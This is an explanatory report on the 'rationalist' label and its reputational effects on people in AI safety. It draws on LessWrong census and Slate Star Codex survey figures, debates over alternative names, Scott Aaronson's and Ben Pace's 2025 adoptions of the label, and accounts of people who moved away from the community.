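# The "rationalist" label in the 2020s and its effect on people working on AI safety

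## What "rationalist" names and who uses the word

Rationalists, in the sense that spread online in the 2010s, are members of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The community's best-known offline centre is the San Francisco Bay Area, although most members live elsewhere. The community did much to turn AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, into a field with jobs and funders.

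Many people in AI safety learned their ideas from rationalists, have rationalist friends or post on the rationalists' forum, but don't call themselves rationalists. Some say they are "rationalist-adjacent" instead. One explanation is that being known as a rationalist has disadvantages. Another is that the word means nothing outside a small circle, so it is hardly worth using. Evidence can help assess both explanations, but it helps to know first what the word refers to and how many people apply it to themselves.

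### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The founding texts are blog posts. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, became its most prolific contributor. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where anyone could post, and moved his essays there. Readers call the collected essays the Sequences. In the 2024 LessWrong census, a volunteer-run survey of the site's users, 41% of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would, brought in more people than any other single source. In the 2023 census, 28.5% of respondents had found LessWrong through the novel and 16.3% through Alexander's blog.

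The Sequences teach readers to look for and correct cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement. For instance, people underestimate how long a project will take even when their earlier projects all ran late. Readers also learn to hold beliefs as probabilities and to revise them by a rule. Someone who thinks a claim is 20% likely, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should move to about 43%, because the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4. Rationalists assign probabilities even to events that nobody can repeat and count, such as a nuclear war this century. When the organiser of the 2023 census asked which lesson people used most, the top answers were a tie between noticing one's own confusion and "making beliefs pay rent", the rule that a belief should lead its holder to expect particular observations.

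Researchers have failed to reproduce some of the psychology behind the early essays, including several famous priming results such as the finding that people walk more slowly after reading words they associate with old age. The essays' general advice about probability and evidence did not depend on those experiments.

Concern about AI risk predates the rationalist community. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, initially to build a superhuman AI. Within a few years he had concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and that most people who heard the argument reasoned badly about it. He wrote the essays on bias partly to teach readers to follow that argument. The rationalist practice of multiplying probabilities by stakes also leads people to focus on AI risk. Someone who does this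 will worry more about a 10% chance of human extinction than about a near-certain but modest harm, whereas people usually tend to dismiss a 10% chance as "unlikely".

Even so, people can be rationalists without being interested in AI. In the 2024 census, 47% of respondents answered "no" when asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Another 24% answered with a plain "yes".

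### A method, a group and an older philosophy

Educated outsiders may first associate "rationalist" with Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, the 17th-century philosophers who held that reason could establish important truths about the world without observation. LessWrong's rationalists hold something close to the opposite view, since they judge a belief by whether it predicts what people will observe. This puts them nearer to the empiricists, the traditional opponents of Descartes's school. The shared name has long been an annoyance, and members have proposed replacements.

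Community members use the word for both a method and a group. As a method, rationality is open to anyone and nobody has mastered it, hence the more modest term "aspiring rationalist". As the name of a group, the word refers to people who read the same sites, go to the same meetups and in some cases share houses or marry. Belonging to the group doesn't prove skill in the method, as a small test in the 2024 census illustrates. The organiser asked half the respondents for the chance of each of two political events, one about tariffs and one about cuts to federal spending, and asked the other half for the chance that both would happen. Both events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, yet the average estimate for both was 25.9%, against 23.1% for the spending cuts alone. The gap is small enough to be chance, but good reasoners should have given a clearly lower estimate for both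 events than for the spending cuts alone.

Alexander made a similar distinction in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*, a July 2019 post on Slate Star Codex. He argued that a blog by a Christian is not always a Christian blog, and that his own was at most a rationalist picnic, open to anyone, rather than a monastery, which would select its members and demand more of them. He doubted that rationality had much practical use for people who were already clever and knew their field. He also insisted that he was not distancing himself from the community, and complained that people on social media announced that he had broken with rationalism every time he wrote anything nuanced about it.

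In this report, "rationalist" means a member of the community around LessWrong and Slate Star Codex unless otherwise noted. We use this sense because a person who may lose a grant or a chance to be heard is much more likely to lose it for associating with that community than for thinking in percentages.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalism and effective altruism (EA) are distinct, though outsiders often take them for one movement. EA is the attempt to do the most good with one's money or working life. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and charity evaluators, and its typical early questions were about malaria nets and how many lives a donation saves. Effective altruists ask what to do for others, whereas rationalists ask how to find out what is true, and a person can be an effective altruist without ever having read LessWrong.

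The two groups mixed early. Effective altruists adopted the rationalists' habit of stating beliefs as probabilities, their respect for forecasters with good records, and much of their concern about AI. In the 2023 census, 28% of respondents considered themselves members of EA, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. In the 2024 census, the shares were 26%, 31% and 43%.

Donations separate the groups more sharply than self-description does. A standard commitment in EA is the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of one's income. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports that the median donation among employed respondents was $300 a year, or 0.7% of income, which Alexander called very disappointing. About one respondent in ten gave at least 10%. In his 2019 post, Alexander listed separate places for readers who wanted actual rationality or EA. The rationality list had LessWrong,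 AI safety groups and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, while the EA list had Giving What We Can, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and EA's own forum.

The distinction matters when judging evidence about reputation, because a funder may leave an organisation that belongs to both communities, or a journalist may attack it, for reasons unrelated to the word "rationalist".

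### How many people use the word for themselves

The closest figure to an answer is in the same 2019 post, where Alexander wrote that "only 13% of SSC [Slate Star Codex] commenters identify as rationalists". He added that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there. He took the figure from his annual reader survey, probably the latest one at the time, which 8,171 people had answered, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019).

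It is unclear whether Alexander's 13% refers to everyone who took his survey or only to those who comment. He wrote "commenters", but most people who take the survey rarely or never comment, and those who do are not typical of his readers. In 2017 only 45 of 5,335 respondents commented many times a week. On a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), these 45 averaged 6.3, against 4.5 for readers who never commented. The 13% comes to about a thousand people if he meant everyone who took the survey, but far fewer if he meant only commenters, in which case it is weak evidence about the readership as a whole.

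The other difficulty is the wording of the survey question. "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'aspiring rationalist'?" appears in the form for what seems to be Slate Star Codex's 2020 survey, and again in the blog's undated *SSC Survey* form, next to questions on transhumanism, neoreaction and EA. A regular LessWrong user could answer yes but still reject the label "rationalist" on its own, and someone who identifies as a rationalist in the method sense but never visits LessWrong could answer no.

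Newer figures from Alexander's surveys are hard to find. The form behind *2022 ACX Survey Results*, from Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the successor to his first blog, still has items called "LW ID" and "EA ID", and 7,341 people filled it in. But his summaries of the next two rounds, *ACX Survey Results 2024* (5,981 respondents) and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (5,975), include no percentage for identification. In the 2025 summary, he highlighted the answers on Donald Trump, long COVID, architecture and the punishment of shoplifters.

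The LessWrong censuses included more direct questions, but these changed each year. The 2022 census listed neighbouring communities but had no item for rationalists as such. In 2023, respondents rated themselves from 1 to 7 on several identities. In 2024, they said whether they were members of various communities, including LessWrong.

| Survey | Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, reported in 2019 | "Less Wronger or 'aspiring rationalist'" (wording of a later form) | up to 8,171 | 13% identify |
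| LessWrong census 2023 | "Rationalist", scale of 1 to 7 | 473 | mean 5.4; 78% chose 5 or higher |
| LessWrong census 2023 | "Effective Altruist", scale of 1 to 7 | 469 | mean 4.0; 44% chose 5 or higher |
| LessWrong census 2024 | Member of the LessWrong community? | 264 | 45.5% yes, 42.4% sorta, 12.1% no |
| LessWrong census 2024 | Member of the EA community? | 265 | 26.0% yes, 30.6% sorta, 43.4% no |

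In the 2023 census, "rationalist" had the highest average of the seven identities listed, ahead of "good person" at 4.8. But the list also included traits such as "contrarian", "risk-neutral" and "bystander", so many respondents may have rated how rational they try to be rather than their attachment to the group. An open question in the same census is better evidence of that attachment. Asked for the most important community in their lives, 40 people wrote family, 33 wrote rationality or something like it, and 16 wrote EA.

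The 2024 result is more surprising. The respondents had chosen to fill in a long questionnaire about LessWrong, yet only 45% gave a plain yes when asked whether they belonged to it. Counting "sorta" as a yes raises the figure to 88%. Since one answer option makes that much difference, it is risky to rely on the 13% or any other single number.

*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) asks readers who are thinking "eh, I'm not really a rationalist, more just rationalist adjacent" to take part anyway, as a control group. Declining the label while keeping the ideas, the friends or the work (label avoidance) is thus familiar enough even on LessWrong for an organiser to plan around it. None of the published figures on identification show why people decline. Some may worry that the label would count against them, and others may dislike joining things or find the word pompous.

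### Why the census cannot measure the community

*The LessWrong Community Census* records that Alexander started the census and later handed it on. It drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Turnout is a poor measure of the community's size, because people find the census only if they happen to see a post about it. Alexander's survey of his blog's readers, which all subscribers receive by email, had steadier turnout, with between about 6,000 and 8,200 people answering each survey from 2018 to 2025.

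The changes from year to year were mostly in the effort behind the census. The 2020 round, reported in *2020 lesswrong demographics survey results* (Jacobs, 2020), was one user's private project. According to a comment under the results, the moderators had left the post in the personal blog category, away from the front page. A new organiser revived the census in 2022. *2022 Survey Results* puts 172 of the 186 answers in the first week, so the count depended on who saw the announcement when it was fresh. In 2023 the organiser advertised in one place after another to see which worked, and tripled the turnout. In 2024 a busy December left less time for advertising, and turnout fell by half. How long the survey stayed open also mattered. *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,503 answers in 27 days, compared with 1,636 in 40 days the year before, and attributes the difference to the shorter run.

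The group the census aims to cover has also changed. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited people who "identify as a LessWronger", but also those who hardly read the site and only follow other rationalist blogs or love the Harry Potter novel. In *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), the organiser wanted to cover much of the "rationalist diaspora", meaning the places to which LessWrong's users and ideas had spread. Respondents are also unusually active. In 2024, 27% of them had written at least one post that reached the front page, which cannot be true of the site's readers in general. Adding the census to Alexander's survey to get a total would count many people twice, because almost half of the 2022 respondents had taken both.

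These surveys support only a rough estimate of the community's size. Several thousand people have at some point felt close enough to it to answer a questionnaire about it, and fewer call themselves rationalists without a qualifier. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) opens with the question of how many members there are and gives the answer "I don't know", and nobody has given a better answer since.

Outsiders' opinions are even harder to find. No public poll appears to have asked about rationalists by name. Alexander came close in 2017, when he asked his readers for their opinion of the rationalist community and then paid a hundred online workers in the United States and Britain to take a slightly edited version of the survey. He reported the workers' politics, test scores and mental health, but gave no figure for their view of rationalists. Any estimate of how many people know the word, or what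 they think of the people it describes, has to rely on how journalists, funders and politicians use it.

### Liability and niche identity

The label is a liability if people lose audience, money, political access or credibility because of it. People who forecast human extinction will meet disbelief whatever they are called, so that disbelief is not evidence that the label hurts them. Two comments on Alexander's 2019 post illustrate this. One reader wrote that EA's mixture of fundraising against a world-ending threat, unconventional sexual practices and half-religious doctrines set off loud warning bells. Another agreed that a campaign against an AI threat used up all of a movement's "weirdness points" at once. Both objected to what the movement did and believed, so dropping the word "rationalist" would not have won them over.

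The "rationalist" label is a niche identity if a small group uses it among themselves and it means little or nothing to most outsiders. A poll would be the best test of how widely the word is recognized, but newspapers offer a rough substitute. As long as reporters have to explain who rationalists are, their editors assume that readers do not know. Once the word appears in headlines or political speeches without explanation, it is no longer niche.

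The claim that the "rationalist" label is a liability would be wrong if people who adopted it kept their readers, funders and invitations, and if people who dropped it gained nothing.

Audience is the easiest to check because subscriber counts, book sales and traffic are recorded. When a writer adopts or drops the label at a known date, we can compare the figures before and after. Money means grants, donations and salaries. If a funder leaves and gives the association as the reason, that is strong evidence. An unexplained departure proves little, since budgets and priorities change for many reasons.

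Political access covers meetings with officials, invitations to testify, and appointments. Harm to it may be public, as when a politician uses the word against somebody, or go unseen, as when an invitation never comes. Harm to credibility is the hardest to measure. A useful sign is a critic citing membership as a reason to dismiss a claim without answering it. A bad review that addresses the argument does not count. Members have some sense of the group's reputation. In 2022, 10% of census respondents said LessWrong was a cult and 27% said "maybe", although the question followed two about strangers in hooded robes, so some answers may have been jokes.

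Both claims can be true. Most voters may never have heard of rationalists, even if every congressional aide who works on AI and every programme officer at a foundation knows who they are. The label would then reduce funding and access for people who carry it, without affecting their general audience. It can also hurt one person and help another. A civil servant may need to keep a distance from rationalists, while a blogger may get half of their readers from the group. And a little-known label can quickly become widely known if a scandal or political fight puts it in the news.

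Label avoidance distorts the evidence on all four measures. People who expect the word to hurt them have the most reason to drop it or never adopt it, so those who still publicly call themselves rationalists are disproportionately people who can do so without much harm. Their success could mean that the word is harmless, or that everyone it would have harmed had already avoided it. Any count of successful rationalists is therefore weaker evidence than cases in which a person changed their self-description, or in which a funder or official gave the association as a reason for a decision.

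## Two people who adopted the label in 2025

In June 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson adopted the "rationalist" label in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, after avoiding it for years. Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, did the same in November in a post called *I am a rationalist*. Some of their reasons for waiting were complaints about the name that members of the community have made for many years. Members have also proposed several other names.

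### Objections to the name

The most obvious complaint is that someone who says "I'm a rationalist" seems to be boasting that they reason well and implying that other people don't. One LessWrong user explained the problem with an imaginary dispute about penicillin. A newcomer could tell what the two sides disagreed about if they called themselves Penicillists and Anti-Penicillists, but not if they called themselves Accuracyists and Realityists, since each side would only be declaring itself right in advance. A rationalist who warns about AI has a similar problem, because the label implies that the warning rests on good reasoning, which is what a sceptic wants to dispute.

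Another complaint is that the word has come to name a group instead of a method. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky used "rationalist" for anyone trying to reason better, but by 2020 it mostly meant a social circle. Critics inside the community accuse members of switching between the two meanings as it suits them. They say that members, when challenged, define a rationalist as a person who studies how to form true beliefs, which hardly anyone could object to, but otherwise use the word for fans of Yudkowsky and Alexander, and their friends. One defender replied that people often switch out of modesty, since "I'm in this social circle" sounds humbler than "I'm part of this important project".

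Some members would object to any group name. They often cite *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham argues that online discussions of religion go badly, unlike those of the programming language JavaScript, because people treat religion and politics as part of who they are and so defend their positions instead of examining them. He advises readers to let as few things as possible into their identity. Someone who follows this advice will decline the rationalist label even if it has an excellent reputation, so avoidance alone doesn't prove that the label harms those who use it.

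The word's older meaning in 17th-century philosophy bothers some members more than others, since few people outside philosophy and intellectual history know it. When a reader raised it, Aaronson replied that some people would see one real resemblance to Descartes's school, an extreme optimism about working things out from first principles. Another reader pointed to a third meaning, from the freethinkers and secularists who founded a Rationalist Association in the late 19th century, and thought Yudkowsky would have had quite a bit in common with them.

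### The proposed replacements

"Aspiring rationalist" was the most popular alternative, and Yudkowsky used it. But in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, a post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that rationalists kept trying to popularize the phrase but kept failing because it was too long. Others doubted that it helped even when people used it. One user said "aspiring rationalist" for a while, then gave up after reflecting that guitarists don't call themselves aspiring guitarists. The phrase also doesn't help a listener who doesn't know what a rationalist is. In the discussion of *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful*, one commenter thought the question unimportant and recommended using more words wherever the difference mattered.

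A second approach was to give the two meanings separate names. One user reported in 2020 that they had spent a year reserving "rationalist" for people who had seriously studied the skills of finding the truth, and calling the social group "LessWrong folk" or the "Berkeley Rationality Community". This avoids switching between meanings, but the new names don't fit someone in another country who reads only Alexander's blog. Another user replied that most outsiders would keep saying "the rationalists" anyway.

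*Let's Rename Ourselves The "Metacognitive Movement"* was a more ambitious proposal. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, so the name describes an activity without implying that members are good at it. The post also gives a case for keeping the old name, which is that people already recognise it. Its author guessed that, among the people members talk to, far more would associate "rationalist movement" with LessWrong than with the old philosophers.

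Critics of the proposal replied that thinking about thinking is only a means to what rationalists want, which is true beliefs and good results, and that deliberating less is sometimes the way to get them. A group named after deliberation might find this harder to admit. Others thought the word was weak, since failing to use metacognition sounds much less dangerous than being irrational. After reading the objections, the proposer largely agreed. The proposer now thought that the ambition that embarrassed people about "rationalist" was the purpose of the word, and that softer versions were ways for members to make themselves look small.

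Other suggestions included "error-reductionists" and "cognitive rationalists", or "cograts" for short. *What should rationalists call themselves* included a poll on the question and cited complaints about the existing name from Yudkowsky himself and the economist Tyler Cowen. A commenter asked what "rationalist" was failing to do and why another self-chosen name would do it better.

None of the replacements caught on, probably mainly because nobody had the authority to make people switch. A new name works only if nearly everyone adopts it at about the same time, and even Yudkowsky could not make that happen. One supporter of a change suggested persuading prominent people and organisations one at a time and then announcing the switch together, so that anyone who kept the old name would look left behind. Nobody seems to have done this. At least one member preferred having no good name, arguing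 that naming a group is a step towards giving it an ideology.

The word "rationalist" is also hard to avoid because English has no other handy noun for people who practise rationality. In one discussion on LessWrong, a user searched the site and found 3,720 results for "rationality" but only 251 for "rationalism". Members evidently disliked the "-ism", but another user found about four thousand results for "rationalists".

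Members therefore used the word mainly with each other. In *Should we stop using the term rationalist*, some participants said they never used it, while one kept it as shorthand among people who already knew what it meant. In another discussion, a user thought the word was too deeply embedded in LessWrong to abandon but advised against using it with outsiders because it lowered the speaker's status.

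### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who studies the theory of quantum computing and writes the long-running blog Shtetl-Optimized. He adopted the label at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers held at Lighthaven in Berkeley. He told Alexander that, after years of being coy about it, he was finally ready to become a rationalist. Alexander replied that Aaronson had joined two decades earlier without realising it. After returning home, Aaronson gave his blog's readers four reasons for the delay.

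The first was AI. Fifteen years earlier he had shared the rationalists' interests and most of their opinions, but he could not understand why they worried so much about superhuman AI rather than other science-fiction scenarios or more immediate dangers. He has since dropped that objection and spends part of his time on AI alignment. He thinks the rationalists' biggest mistake about AI was expecting it too late, because they overestimated how many new ideas it would need. Their focus on AI had once kept him away, but he now has colleagues among them and used part of the conference for research meetings.

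His second reason was the rationalists' way of life. He pictured people in their twenties who worked for short-lived organisations they had invented, lived in group houses, and experimented with sex and psychedelic drugs. He was a middle-aged, monogamous professor with two children. By 2025 many rationalists had married or had children, and at a session on parenting he met people who shared his worries about schools and screens. One commenter objected that the picture had never fitted the many members who know the community only online and will never visit California. If so, the reputation of one local scene partly put Aaronson off.

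Thirdly, the community reminded him of a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru. Yudkowsky wrote in parables and taught that a small group who understood the danger had to steer the future, and groups with that kind of message have a poor record. At the conference, Aaronson saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else. He also thought Yudkowsky had largely handed over to others, such as Alexander and the AI writers Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz. This is the weakest of his four answers, because an invited speaker who has known many of the participants for years is unlikely to see a group's worst problems in one weekend, even if they existed.

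Aaronson's last reason, which he called the deepest, was his fear that people whose approval he wanted, including academic colleagues and strangers on the internet, would sneer at him. For years he looked for an explanation of the community's appeal so reasonable that it would silence them. In 2020 he thought the rationalists might collapse under the *New York Times* article on Slate Star Codex and attacks from websites that mock them. Five years later he found them thriving. He wrote that he stopped caring about the sneers only after years of psychological struggle and "solidifying my own place in the world".

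He also said that none of his beliefs had changed. He was still an academic, a Democratic voter and a liberal Zionist, and the first thing he did as a rationalist was argue with Alexander and others about consciousness. Aaronson suspects it may matter that nobody can copy or rewind a living brain as they can a computer program, and he considers this his biggest disagreement with most rationalists. He admitted that he may have picked the argument partly to prove his independence.

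His case is unusually helpful because his beliefs stayed the same and only the label changed. If people treated him differently afterwards, they would be reacting to the label. But the effect would probably be small, because anyone who followed his blog already knew that he had rationalist friends and liked their ideas.

### Ben Pace

Pace, by contrast, was clearly a rationalist in the social sense, since he helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven. In *I am a rationalist*, he described himself as a fairly central example of what people mean by the word: someone from LessWrong's school of thought who has a strong interest in human rationality, can write down Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities), and belongs to a network of similar people. Yet for most of his life he had not identified as a rationalist.

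One of his worries was that people would see him as just another member of a tribe, but this had eased over the previous six to twelve months. Groups such as effective altruists now dealt with him directly and could less easily say false things about him. He wrote that he had more status than before, so people could see his own character and role more clearly.

He had also worried about becoming tribal himself, because members of a group feel tempted to defend it. But he now rarely felt that urge. A few days earlier, at a residency for bloggers, he had heard people criticise rationalists in ways that seemed wrong to him, and had felt no strong need to correct them.

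He still had a third objection, to the name itself, but he no longer thought it a good enough reason to refuse. Nobody chose the name, he argued, so rejecting it could not be a protest against leaders' poor judgement, as it could be in a company or a religion. It spread largely because other people wanted a word for the group, as happened with existentialism, neoliberalism and New Atheism. Refusing it would only confuse people, because the group exists and he belongs to it. He rejected "aspiring rationalist" for a similar reason, since outsiders would adopt the phrase only if members corrected them every time and were very annoying about it.

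Pace somewhat understates the community's own part in the name. Yudkowsky wrote about how to become a better rationalist long before most outsiders had heard of the group, and members kept using the word among themselves. But Pace's practical point doesn't depend on the history. One person refusing the label won't change what everyone else says, and a LessWrong administrator who denies being a rationalist will mostly sound evasive. Aaronson gave a similar reason in his comments, writing that he hadn't invented these names and disliked it when people refused accepted ones to score ideological points.

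Pace says that the label conveys a lot of information that he would otherwise have to spell out. This is true on LessWrong and in parts of the technology industry, where people already know the word. Elsewhere, he would probably have to explain what it means.

His announcement drew little attention. The next day it had 37 points and no comments (LessWrong, 2025), while a post about NATO's military edge, published the same day as his, had 114 points and 67 comments.

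### Standing and the cost of the label

Both men say that the word became easier to accept as their position grew stronger. This suggests that the label most harms people whose position is insecure. Pace's account offers a plausible explanation. A funder who knows only that an applicant is a rationalist has to judge by whatever they have heard about rationalists. After following the applicant's work for ten years, the funder has much better evidence and learns little from the label. Aaronson describes a more emotional change, in which the sneers continued but he had less need for the approval of the people sneering.

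His account only partly supports the idea. His first three reasons weakened because AI advanced, rationalists grew older and he saw the community up close, and none of these changes depended on his standing. A secure job was not enough either, since he had been a professor in Texas since 2016 and did not adopt the label until 2025.

The community's standing also rose over the same period. One of Aaronson's commenters argued that rationalists now had more wealth and influence than their most fervent detractors. If that made the label easier to use, it should have become easier for junior people to use too. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what happened to unknown researchers who used the label in the same years.

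Aaronson and Pace are also a poor sample. Both volunteered, and both wrote for readers who were likely to approve. The cases are not independent, since Aaronson made up his mind at a venue that Pace helps to run. Both also wrote when they adopted the label, before they could have lost any readers, grants or invitations because of it.

Aaronson chooses which comments to publish, so his comment section is friendlier than the general public would be. Many readers congratulated him, but one called the name silly and asked why the group didn't go all the way and call itself "The Good People". Another compared it to calling oneself a patriot or a Christian. The writer Freddie deBoer attacked the claims about AI, saying there was no empirical evidence for "AI maximalism". Aaronson asked him what could change the mind of someone who had been sceptical in 2015 and whose views had not changed massively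 since. A reader who said that Yudkowsky's rationalism had made their life worse told Aaronson that he saw only "the most socialized and successful" rationalists. Aaronson is successful himself, so his own experience may not be typical either.

Reactions were harsher on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A copy of the thread on frontpage shows 192 comments in the first five hours. One early commenter joked that rationalists are the people who failed to notice that calling yourself a rationalist is generally not rational. Another accused them of wanting the prestige of the word without earning it. Someone posted an encyclopedia entry about the 17th-century philosophers to explain rationalism, and another user pointed out that this was a different meaning of the word. A few people defended labels as useful.

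Much of the hostility in the thread had little to do with the name. One commenter found rationalists "full of themselves" and thought their certainty about AI showed a lack of humility. Another said many readers of Astral Codex Ten believed in pseudoscience about race and intelligence. But by calling himself a rationalist, Aaronson invited these critics to hold him answerable for opinions he may not share, which is the problem Pace had worried about.

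Contempt from pseudonymous strangers can do little harm to a tenured professor, but it would matter more coming from an employer or close friends. How likely they are to feel it probably depends on where the person using the label works and lives. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist blogs as a literary genre, credits them with outsized influence in Silicon Valley, so an employer there is more likely than most to know the blogs and perhaps to like them.

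The label doesn't always hurt people with low standing, either. One reader who congratulated Aaronson had identified as a rationalist in Israel since about 2012. He had no large online audience and hardly any contact with the Bay Area. He didn't mention being penalised for the label, and it is hard to see who would have penalised him. The label is probably riskiest for people in between, who have begun a public career but still depend on outsiders' good opinion, such as a young researcher applying to a sceptical department.

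Adopting the label has a drawback that grows with a person's standing, which the same reader inadvertently described. He had valued Aaronson's praise of the rationalists because it came from someone outside the community, and it had reassured him that he "wasn't crazy". Once an eminent outsider joins, his support is no longer independent, and anyone who distrusts rationalists can discount it.

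## Former members and effective altruists who stepped back

Aaronson and Pace adopted the "rationalist" label after years of being close to the community. Other people have moved away from it. Some stopped going to meetups but still reason much as rationalists taught them to. Others reject the identity because they dislike how members talk and live. In 2024, a number of effective altruists wanted their whole movement to distance itself from the rationalists. In 2025, some writers applied the label to the Zizians, a group that police linked to six deaths and that had broken with the community years earlier.

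### Leaving the company and keeping the ideas

Julia Wise found effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist movement in about 2011, but stayed only in EA. She has spent much of her career at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups and conferences, and in May 2025 she drafted an account of her time with each movement. EA felt like coming home because its members cared as much as she did about saving lives. The rationalist site LessWrong felt stranger, since she had studied sociology and was used to thinking about ethics and emotions, not statistics or economics. Its intensity both fascinated her and put her off. She found its users picky and disagreeable, but she learned reasoning skills from them. LessWrong was also one of the best places to discuss EA ideas before EA had a name. Her first post, in 2011, was about what effective altruists now call "earning to give", or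 taking a well-paid job in order to donate more.

Wise went to LessWrong meetups in Boston because she enjoyed discussing ideas, but she hosted EA meetups because she thought the movement was saving lives. After she had children, she stayed involved in EA and dropped out of the rationalist community, though she kept its mental habits. When something she had written didn't feel right, she would imagine how a rationalist critic would respond, which often helped her avoid sloppy reasoning. She still values Robin Hanson's work, which she finds by turns infuriating and illuminating. She also values some techniques from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), such as goal factoring, in which a person lists the aims an activity serves and asks whether something else would serve them better.

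She left a social scene when she had less room for it, as people leave most hobbies, and she reports no harm from the label. She has not renounced anything, but she objects to some ideas and actions of the thinkers she learns from, and she tells readers they needn't engage with a space that gives them the creeps.

Many effective altruists probably owe something similar to LessWrong. Wise cites EA's 2024 survey, in which 7% of respondents had learned about EA through the site, more than through Giving What We Can and the charity evaluator GiveWell combined.

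*Why I'm not a rationalist (clean version)*, an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, is much more critical. The blogger grants that rationalism gives people some insights and like-minded company, but thinks most people should dabble in it and then move on. In the blogger's view, the trouble starts when someone makes it a central part of their identity. Graham gave similar advice about identity in general, but the blogger reached this view after spending time with rationalists.

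Most of the complaints are about how members behave. The blogger compares them to foodies, who turn the enjoyment of food into a personality, and says many have gathered little more than trivia. They neglect exercise, sport and ordinary dating, where a good theory is little help. They invent terms for familiar things, such as "updating your priors" for challenging one's assumptions. They also reinvent old ideas, as when Alexander wrote an essay on morality that, in the blogger's view, arrived at Aristotle's virtue ethics.

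For a long time, utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, was the only belief system that made sense to the blogger. Meeting rationalists and effective altruists also made the blogger less utilitarian. After watching people try to calculate how many insects are worth a human life, the blogger concluded that the calculations relied on too many hidden assumptions to be useful.

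Renaming the group would not answer any of these complaints, and declining the name does not give much protection. The blogger's main example of an intellectual foodie is the economist Tyler Cowen, whom the blogger describes as not technically a rationalist, only "adjacent". In the same essay, the blogger praises Alexander, who is about as central to the community as anyone, as one of its most consistently good thinkers.

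One reader replied that every movement begins with a core of interesting people and then loses them, until those who remain are more neurotic and more rigid in their views. The reader called this "evaporative cooling". If this is true of rationalists, avoiding the label worsens its reputation, because each well-adjusted person who drops it leaves it to people who make a poorer impression. Wise's quiet departure fits this pattern, but Aaronson's arrival doesn't, since someone like him would have been expected to stay away by 2025.

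These two accounts are weak evidence on whether the label is a liability. Neither writer mentions gaining or losing a reader, a grant or a job by leaving, and neither describes a career in AI safety, where funders and officials are most likely to recognise the word. Public departures are also probably unrepresentative. A researcher who fears the label has good reason to leave quietly, because announcing the departure would reveal the past association to future employers. The people who left for postrationalism are easier to find, since they took up a new identity and wrote about it.

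### The argument over separating the two movements

Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven in June 2024, included several speakers known for their views on race and genetics. Effective altruists argued on the EA Forum about whether the organisers should have invited them. Good Ventures, one of EA's largest funders, had stopped funding work connected with rationalists. Some effective altruists concluded that their movement should separate from the rationalist community.

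One forum member wrote a post against this trend, and later added a note asking readers not to treat it as a post about Manifest. The argument depends on distinguishing the group, spelled "Rationality" with a capital R, from the method, spelled "rationality" with a small one. The member links the group with jargon, polyamory and a taste for "decoupling", or discussing an idea apart from its associations and social consequences.

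The post accepts that effective altruists may have good reasons to leave the rationalist community, such as disliking how its members argue, disagreeing with common opinions there, or worrying about bad press. It argues that giving up rationality with a small r would be far more radical, because effective altruists choose between charities and causes by reasoning about evidence. Early members considered calling effective altruism "rational altruism". The post concludes that effective altruists who move away from rationalists should invest more in good reasoning, since somebody else will have to do the work that rationalists have been doing for them.

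Several readers thought the post attacked a position that nobody held. One of them moderately disliked the community and moderately doubted that teaching people to reason better was a good use of charitable money, but said that neither view implied that reasoning was unimportant. This reader compared being against small-r rationality to being against kindness. Their objection to rationalists was that they were often not that rational in practice and were too open to racism and sexism.

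The post's author replied that nobody would reject good reasoning on purpose, but people might neglect it as a side effect of avoiding rationalists. A conference organiser might leave out a talk on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because the subject sounded rationalist. A funder might turn down a website that teaches reasoning, because explaining the difference between the two r's would take too much nuance. Someone choosing introductory reading might skip the links to LessWrong.

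If this happens, the label harms people who have never used it, such as the speaker on prediction markets. A reader had asked for real cases, but the author described what such cases would probably look like, and the thread doesn't contain any real ones.

Other participants proposed getting the small r from somewhere else. One came from scientific scepticism, the tradition of the magician James Randi, who exposed people claiming psychic powers, and thought it a more natural basis for EA. The post's author tried to follow this advice and soon arrived at *Rationally Speaking*, the podcast of a sceptics' group in New York. Its host, Julia Galef, was a co-founder of CFAR. Another participant thought that cognitive psychology already covered everything useful, and that rationalists had repackaged the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists best known for studying biases. The author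 answered that about three of the 65 chapters in a recent academic handbook of rationality are directly about those two.

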